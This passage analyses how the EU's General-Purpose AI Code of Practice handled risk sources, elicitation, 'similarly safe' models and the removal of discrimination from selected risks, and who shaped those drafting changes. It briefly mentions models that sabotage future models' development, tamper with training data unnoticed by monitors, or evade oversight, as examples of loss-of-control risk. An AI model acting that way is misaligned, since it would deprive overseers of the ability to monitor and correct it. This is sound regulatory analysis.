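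Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, is the most demanding of these rules. The final Code adds affordances to what testers must elicit. This is slightly odd, because testers provide affordances such as internet access rather than drawing them out of the model. It probably means that they should test a model with the tools it will have in use.

The rest of the appendix supports that reading. Testers have to match how people are expected to use the model, with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan, remember and carry out long tasks). They look at products the company plans or is considering. They also look at existing products the company knows of that are built on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

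This means the company can't test the computer-use model just by asking it to describe how it would fill in a benefit form and recording its mistakes. If rival models already run in products that let them see the screen and try again after an error, the company has to test its own model under similar conditions. It may also have to give the model more computing time, relax limits on how often it can act, or train it further for the task. Retries matter because a fraudster would allow them, and a model that fails half the forms on its first attempt might complete nearly all of them by its third.

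### When a new model is "similarly safe"

Appendix 2 uses the three categories for the opposite purpose, to spare companies from repeating work. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The company may disregard a negligible margin of error, and also minor increases in capabilities that do not materially increase the risk.
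3. The company has no reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk, including from known differences in characteristics such as capabilities, propensities and affordances.

A company that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluations and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to use the list to meet the first condition, because it must go through Measure 2.1 for the new model before it can claim that nothing important has changed.

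Suppose the clerk-like model is the successor to a chatbot. The two models get the same scores on tests of hacking knowledge, but only the new one can operate a desktop. It meets the condition on benchmarks but fails the comparison for cyber offence, because it can carry out steps that the chatbot could only describe. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so the new model might still pass for biological attacks. The company would first have to check whether the model's ability to place orders online makes materials easier to obtain.

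The earlier drafts restricted such comparisons more tightly. The second draft counted two models as similar only if they matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. The third draft required the new model to be derived directly from the older one, for instance by further training. In that draft, the chairs warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole".

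The final definition is much broader. The new model no longer has to descend from the reference model, and the reference model can be another company's if the signatory has enough information about it. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, if the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. This makes the comparison of characteristics much more important. Under the third draft, common descent gave some assurance that two models would behave alike. Now the two models may have nothing in common except similar scores on capability tests, which are poor evidence of similar propensities.

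### Putting the rules into a company's framework

METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a sample safety and security framework, a document the Code requires from signatories. It wrote the sample as if it were an imaginary developer and placed it in the public domain, so companies can copy it. METR based an older version on the third draft. The version of 13 August 2025 draws mainly on the Code's final safety and security chapter, though METR cautions that it may not fully comply with the Code.

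A company that had drafted its own framework from the third draft would have had to revise at least three parts that concern the sources:

- **Identification.** The company would have had to replace a general instruction to consider sources "as appropriate" with the sequence in Measure 2.1, in which it compiles possible risks, analyses them and then decides.
- **Scenarios.** It could have deleted the requirement to name sources in every scenario, but would have been wise to keep it. The sources link what the company finds when it identifies risks to what it tests.
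- **Tiers.** The third draft let companies define a tier by harmful outcomes or scenarios alone. One of its examples, for loss of control, was a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models". That describes behaviour. The final Code requires a definition in terms of capabilities, such as being able to tamper with training data without the company's monitors noticing.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how companies use the sources in practice. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summaries of their reports on individual models need only include high-level descriptions of the results. A reader might learn that a company identified a risk of benefit fraud, but not which sources it used to identify that risk or which other risks it dismissed. The Commission is better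 placed to find out, and it has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The list can also change. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provides for regular review by the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, but signatories would still have to sign any update. Measure 2.1 gives the AI Office a quicker way to raise new risks. If it learned, for example, that fraudsters were using models to file benefit claims, it could tell signatories directly or publish the information, and they would have to consider it the next time they compiled their list of possible risks.

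## Did submissions, the chairs or the AI Office shape the changes?

The chairs had the clearest influence on the list of risk sources. They wrote every draft and rejected the most prominent request, to keep discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. Participants' comments clearly led to changes in some names and duties elsewhere in the Code, and probably to a few added examples in the taxonomy. The AI Office's influence is the hardest to judge, because the Office gave the chairs legal advice that the drafts do not record.

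### What counts as evidence

Suppose an organisation asks for a new entry in November and the chairs add it in December. The organisation may well claim the credit. But hundreds of others were commenting at the same time, and the chairs wrote that they also drew on research literature, international approaches and industry practice. How much credit the organisation deserves depends on what else links its request to the change:

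- The best evidence is an explanation from the drafters. If they wrote that they changed something because of feedback, then feedback mattered, although they seldom said whose.
- Matching wording is weaker evidence. It counts for more if the phrase is unusual or the request very specific.
- If the change merely came later, the request may have had nothing to do with it.

An example of the weakest kind comes from CDT Europe, CDT's Brussels office, which warned the drafters in late 2024 that research leading to a life-saving vaccine can be hard to tell apart from instructions for a biological weapon. In recital (f) of the final Code, Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The two passages express the same concern, but they are more than seven months apart and any biologist could have raised it.

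Even the drafters' explanation of a change is best treated with some caution, because after asking several hundred people for comments, they have an obvious reason to present their decisions as responses to those comments.

### Which responses can the public read?

In the survey form for the first draft, *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the organisers told participants that the final Code should reflect their submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. The legal requirement allowed the drafters to reject a popular request on legal grounds.

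The form had two types of question for each part of the draft, and one was a rating. Ratings contain no wording to compare with the drafts, so even if low scores from many participants had led the chairs to rewrite the section on risk sources, nobody outside the process could have traced the new text to those scores.

CDT Europe published its response to the first draft, and Hugging Face published a summary of its own response. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, announced its comments on the third draft. These groups are unlikely to be typical of participants, because campaigning organisations gain from arguing in public, while companies that want lighter duties have good reason to ask for them quietly.

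For unpublished responses, readers depend on the chairs' notes, which usually refer only to "stakeholders". The chairs were occasionally more specific, as when they wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several small companies and civil society organisations had supported a reference to the EU's whistleblowing directive. They gave no such detail about the risk sources.

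### What the drafters said about their reasons

The chairs described the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as an attempt to find compromises between providers, civil society and others. They also published the considerations they had used to choose the selected risks. Two of these show where some of the ideas came from:

- Major international frameworks had to recognise the risk sufficiently. The chairs named four examples, including work by the United Nations and the OECD, and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety.
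- Somebody had to have shown already that at least parts of the risk could be assessed. The chairs mentioned "some general-purpose AI model providers" first, then the scientific community and other bodies.

This partly supports Hugging Face's suspicion that large developers' safety policies had influenced the choice of risks. If a company already tested whether its models could help with cyber-attacks, cyber offence easily met the second consideration. A risk that no company had studied could meet it only if scientists or others had studied it. The developers could therefore have influenced the list without submitting comments.

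Yoshua Bengio chaired both Working Group 3 and the international report, so some of the ideas may have reached the Code through the chairs' own earlier work.

The third draft has a separate note on changes for each of the four parts of the taxonomy. The chairs mention feedback in only one of these notes, where they credit stakeholders with the return of the name "loss of control". In the note on risk sources, they do not say that anyone asked for changes, although they cite stakeholders in most of their notes on the commitments, from incident reporting to outside evaluation.

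According to a note on the commitment to identify risks, stakeholders had asked for a clearer scope and process, and the chairs responded by specifying how companies should use the taxonomy when they select risks. The list therefore gained its role in risk identification partly because of feedback, though stakeholders may not have asked for that particular role.

The final Code has no notes on changes, which would be the best evidence of what shaped the edits that first appeared in July 2025. The chairs published a statement with the Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. They wrote that the chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and work within "challenging legal constraints". They did not connect any of this to a particular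 entry in the list of risk sources.

The statement reveals more about how the chairs understood systemic risk. They said a core component of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They also asked the Commission to say clearly that companies' duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". By then, critics had been attacking this interpretation for four months.

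### What did the AI Office want?

In an information box at the top of the second draft's taxonomy, the AI Office argued that "systemic risk" is a fundamental notion in the Act and has to mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. It therefore suggested that some of the considerations for identifying risks, and both lists of risks, "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines.

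The argument is sound. Suppose two companies release almost identical models and only one of them has signed the Code. If the Code alone determined which risks are systemic, the other company could claim that a shorter list applied to it, although both have the same duties under the Act. Guidelines from the AI Office would at least address both companies.

The box covers sections 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the draft but not section 3.4, which contains the sources. The most likely reason is that a list of sources doesn't define the legal term "systemic risk", so signatories and other companies can use different lists and still agree on what the term means. The AI Office did not ask in the box for any source to be added, removed or reworded.

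Its suggestion about the lists of risks did not lead to their removal, and the final Code still has the types of risk and the four specified risks in an appendix. But in the third draft and the final text, signatories accept that the Code must be read in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. This lets the AI Office influence what counts as a systemic risk while the lists stay in the Code.

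The legal advice is a bigger unknown. The second draft lists it among the key features of the drafting process, and the third draft's version of that list omits it. The advice may have continued, since the chairs still relied on the AI Office for information about how many companies the rules would cover. The European Commission announced the third draft as the work of independent experts, which fits the chairs' own account but leaves the content of the legal advice unknown. If the AI Office had advised that discrimination did not meet the Act's definition, it would have had a decisive influence on the most disputed change in the taxonomy, and the published documents could still look the same.

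The chairs appear to have had some independence from the AI Office. In their July statement, they said they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the Office how few providers they were drafting for, and they criticised the Commission for lacking the capacity to follow the latest developments in AI. The AI Office did not always follow the chairs' recommendations. In March, the chairs recommended a review of the Code every two years and a procedure for emergency updates, and in July they were still asking the Commission for both.

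### What CDT asked for in 2024

The dispute over fundamental rights is the best case for testing outside influence, because the critics published their requests and the chairs answered some of them.

In its response to the first draft, CDT Europe argued that the taxonomy favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms already backed by evidence. It doubted that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyber-attacks or biological weapons, compared with other technologies. It also thought "loss of control" too vague to evaluate. Researchers had documented bias in existing models, yet discrimination came last on the list. CDT Europe accepted that severity matters as well as probability, but feared that companies would spend their limited resources on the risks named first.

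This was a judgement about the models of late 2024. The argument about priorities also has a weakness, because a risk may have little evidence behind it simply because nobody has tested for it. Still, the requests were specific enough to compare with the next draft.

| CDT Europe's request | What the chairs did in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Remove "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination risk | Kept both words |
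| Add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as systemic risks | Listed both among the additional risks to consider |
| Add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance as systemic risks | Listed "privacy infringements and surveillance" among the additional risks |
| Rank the risks by evidence or state that the order is random | Did neither, though discrimination moved from last place to fourth of five |
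| Define risks more narrowly to protect free expression | Added a note on expression to the discrimination risk and one on research to the weapons risk |

The closest match between a submission and the drafts is in the additional risks. CDT Europe had named four subjects, and all four appear in one short passage of the second draft. The chairs also used the phrase "privacy infringements", which appears in CDT Europe's response.

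The match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because CDT Europe referred to additional systemic risks "contemplated by the draft (and called for by CDT)", and gave sexual abuse material and intimate images as its example. The chairs were therefore already considering at least these two before they received the response. The response may have helped persuade the chairs to add them, or the chairs may have added them anyway. The chairs also put all four subjects on the weaker list, which companies only had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

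The edits on free expression fit CDT Europe's comments well, but other participants probably raised the issue too. CDT Europe had complained that the first draft never mentioned free expression as a value to protect, and had pointed out that every political campaign is an attempt to persuade. In December, the chairs excluded the lawful exercise of free expression from the discrimination risk. Their selected risks also left out "loss of trust in media" and the disinformation that CDT Europe had criticised as vague.

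The chairs ignored CDT Europe's request about "illegal" discrimination. CDT Europe had argued that nobody yet knew exactly how discrimination law applied to general-purpose AI models, so a company might test too narrowly. Equality bodies had also recognised that EU law protects a limited set of characteristics, and were looking at others, such as health status and socio-economic status. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This would have been easier to test for than "illegal" discrimination, because companies would not have had to settle a legal question before interpreting the results.

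### Why discrimination left the selected risks

In March 2025, the chairs removed discrimination from the list of selected risks. They explained in the third draft that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that some serious risks "were found to be better addressed" through other laws or other parts of the AI Act. They did not say who had found this, and it could have been the chairs, the AI Office's lawyers or the companies. In the same note they credited stakeholders with the name "loss of control" but gave no similar credit for this decision, which suggests that they regarded it as their own, or at least preferred to present it as a legal one.

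The second draft suggests an explanation for the removal of discrimination that doesn't involve lobbying. In December, the chairs' first consideration was already whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, but they described discrimination as a risk "from model propensities". Once they applied that consideration more strictly, discrimination was the easiest of the five risks to remove.

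CDT objected a week after the third draft came out. It argued that the chairs had interpreted the Act too narrowly by demanding that a risk come directly from what makes the most advanced models advanced. Its arguments were of unequal strength:

- CDT pointed out that, according to the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A bias in one very popular model can affect far more people than the same bias in an obscure one. This is true, but reach is part of a separate condition in Article 3(65), and meeting that condition doesn't make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.
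- It relied on recital 110, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination. This is a better argument, because the chairs' interpretation makes it hard to see why the legislators included them, although recitals create no duties.
- It cited research on prejudice against African American English. Larger models understood the dialect better and could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is CDT's best argument, because it addresses the chairs' test directly. If the bias grows with the capability, a company cannot dismiss it as a fault of older models. One line of research on one dialect does not show that discrimination in general passes the test, however.

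CDT also accused the chairs of departing from international opinion, since the 2025 edition of the international safety report recognises risks to privacy and the environment. This criticism was awkward for the chairs because they had used the earlier edition as a reference. But CDT was wrong to write that the third draft omitted environmental risk altogether, as the draft lists "risk to the environment" among the other types of risk for companies to consider.

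Several of the legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected in March 2025. They wanted Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to reject a Code that let companies choose whether to assess risks to rights and democracy. In their view, the drafters had confused how regulators decide that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class with which risks its provider must then assess. They argued that advanced capabilities can put a model in the class, but its provider must then assess risks to rights as well. Their account of what they had intended deserves attention, but the adopted text is what binds companies, and Article 3(65) ties the risk itself to high-impact capabilities.

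The critics slightly overstated how voluntary the third draft was. Under that draft, companies "shall" select any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee, if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company that foresaw such a discrimination risk could not have ignored it and still followed the draft. But CDT was right about the likely effect, because each company would have decided for itself whether a risk met the condition, and the chairs wrote in their notes of further risks that providers "may choose to assess".

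### Would other laws have covered the gap?

Suppose a model rates job applicants lower if their letters contain features of a regional dialect, and a dozen firms build recruitment tools on it. Each law the chairs named covers only part of this problem.

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to manage risks to fundamental rights. CDT noted that this duty covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. A recruitment firm can instruct the model to ignore spelling, but it can't retrain another company's model. It may also not know about the bias, because the third draft required model providers to document how they looked for biased training data but not to share that documentation with the firms that use the model.

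The General Data Protection Regulation protects the applicants' personal data. Whether the regulation applies to the model itself depends on the case, according to a European Data Protection Board opinion that CDT cited.

The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to fundamental rights. The recruitment tools would not qualify. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and does not require them to assess these risks.

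So the chairs' reason was weak for bias that begins in the model. It was somewhat better for intimate images, because the Digital Services Act does apply when they spread on a large platform. In her response to the third draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle built around the same engine. Carmakers would struggle to separately repair a fault in an engine they all use.

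The change also affected later steps. In the third draft, companies had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, only for the selected risks. CDT pointed out that companies would therefore set no such limits for risks to rights. Outside evaluators would not necessarily assess those risks, because they had to cover only the ones the company had identified.

### Was the final Code a concession?

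The final Code requires companies to pay more attention to rights than the third draft did. Under the third draft, they would have consulted the list that included rights only "as appropriate". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that they must now start from a list of possible risks based on types that include fundamental rights. A company that never considers rights therefore breaks a specific procedural rule.

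But the critics wanted risks to rights on the list that every company must assess in full, and neither discrimination nor privacy is among the four specified risks. The Code also kept the condition that CDT disliked, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. In their July statement, the chairs defended that condition and asked the Commission to enforce it.

Some of the rights-related entries among the sources were already in the third draft. It listed "discriminatory bias" as a propensity, and its definition of lawlessness covered disregard for people's legally protected interests. The chairs wrote both before CDT published its objections in March, so neither can be a concession to those objections.

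The only two later additions were the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and the mention of fundamental rights as an example under misalignment with human values. CDT had not asked for any change to the list of sources. Its argument that risks to rights "do emerge from high-impact capabilities" resembles the idea behind the new capability, since both treat a violation of rights as something a model's abilities can cause. But the wording is different, and the chairs had four months of other comments and meetings to draw on.

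The two additions were probably a response to the dispute as a whole, since it is hard to think of another reason for adding rights to the list of capabilities so late. If so, they were a minor concession, because a company can consider these sources carefully and still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

### Companies and their access to the drafters

The published evidence about companies is thinner, but the chairs' notes to the third draft give some idea of what they wanted. The chairs cited stakeholders when they made several changes that mainly helped providers:

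- A company could refuse to work with an outside evaluator who would not respect its trade secrets.
- Companies had until November 2025 to find suitable evaluators, because stakeholders doubted that enough existed.
- The chairs narrowed the forecasting duty to capabilities, because stakeholders had said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict.
- Risk tiers became optional for risks outside the selected list.

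The notes do not name any company, but worries about trade secrets almost certainly came from firms that have them. The notes cite feedback for the change to the tiers, which is the change most relevant to the taxonomy, but not for the removal of discrimination from the selected risks. Together, the two changes meant that companies no longer had to define tiers for discrimination, so stakeholders helped to produce that result even if none had asked for discrimination to leave the list.

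Feedback sometimes made the rules stricter. Stakeholders thought 12 months was too short a time to keep records of serious incidents, and the chairs raised it to 36 months. The chairs also kept "loss of control" among the selected risks despite CDT Europe's doubts. Stakeholders had persuaded them to restore that name, but the drafts contain no evidence that the chairs needed persuading to keep the risk itself.

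Providers had more formal access than civil society groups. In their opening statements to the second and third drafts, the chairs listed workshops for providers but no equivalent for civil society. There was a practical case for this, since the companies that train these models know best how long a test would take. Civil society groups could still comment through the surveys and take part in the working groups.

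The workshops make it hard to compare the influence of companies and campaigning groups fairly. The drafts do not record what companies said there, and spoken remarks leave no text to compare with the next draft. Searching for matching wording will therefore tend to reveal the influence of campaigning groups and miss that of companies. If no company submission matches an entry, that does not show that companies had little influence on it.

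Taking part in the process did not guarantee results either. CAIDP participated in the plenary and belonged to three of the four working groups, including the one on risk assessment, but it concluded that the third draft's requirements "move further away" from the Act's spirit and from the protection of fundamental rights.

### How strong is each attribution?

The grades in the table describe the evidence for who or what caused a change, not whether the change was good. "Unexplained" means the chairs gave no specific reason and no published submission discussed here proposed a similar change.

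| Change | Date | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" leaves the headings | December 2024 | The chairs' note on capabilities, which does not mention the word | Partly explained, by the chairs |
| Automated AI research becomes a capability | December 2024 | Hugging Face had made nearly the same point | Matched |
| Privacy, surveillance and sexual imagery join the additional risks | December 2024 | CDT Europe had asked for them, but the chairs were already considering some | Matched, with a rival explanation |
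| Notes protect research and free expression | December 2024 | CDT Europe had raised both, in different words | Came later |
| "Loss of control" returns as a name | March 2025 | The chairs cite stakeholders | Explained |
| The taxonomy gains a clearer role in selecting risks | March 2025 | The chairs cite requests for clarity | Explained, though nobody is known to have asked for this solution |
| Discrimination leaves the selected risks | March 2025 | The chairs cite the Act's definition and other laws | Explained, but not who made the case for it |
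| Tools, physical systems and evading oversight join the capabilities | March 2025 | The chairs mention only refinement and clarification | Unexplained |
| Companies must start from a list that includes rights | July 2025 | CDT and the Act's negotiators had objected in March | Came later |
| Fundamental rights join the capabilities and the misalignment entries | July 2025 | The same objections, though CDT had not asked for new sources | Came later |
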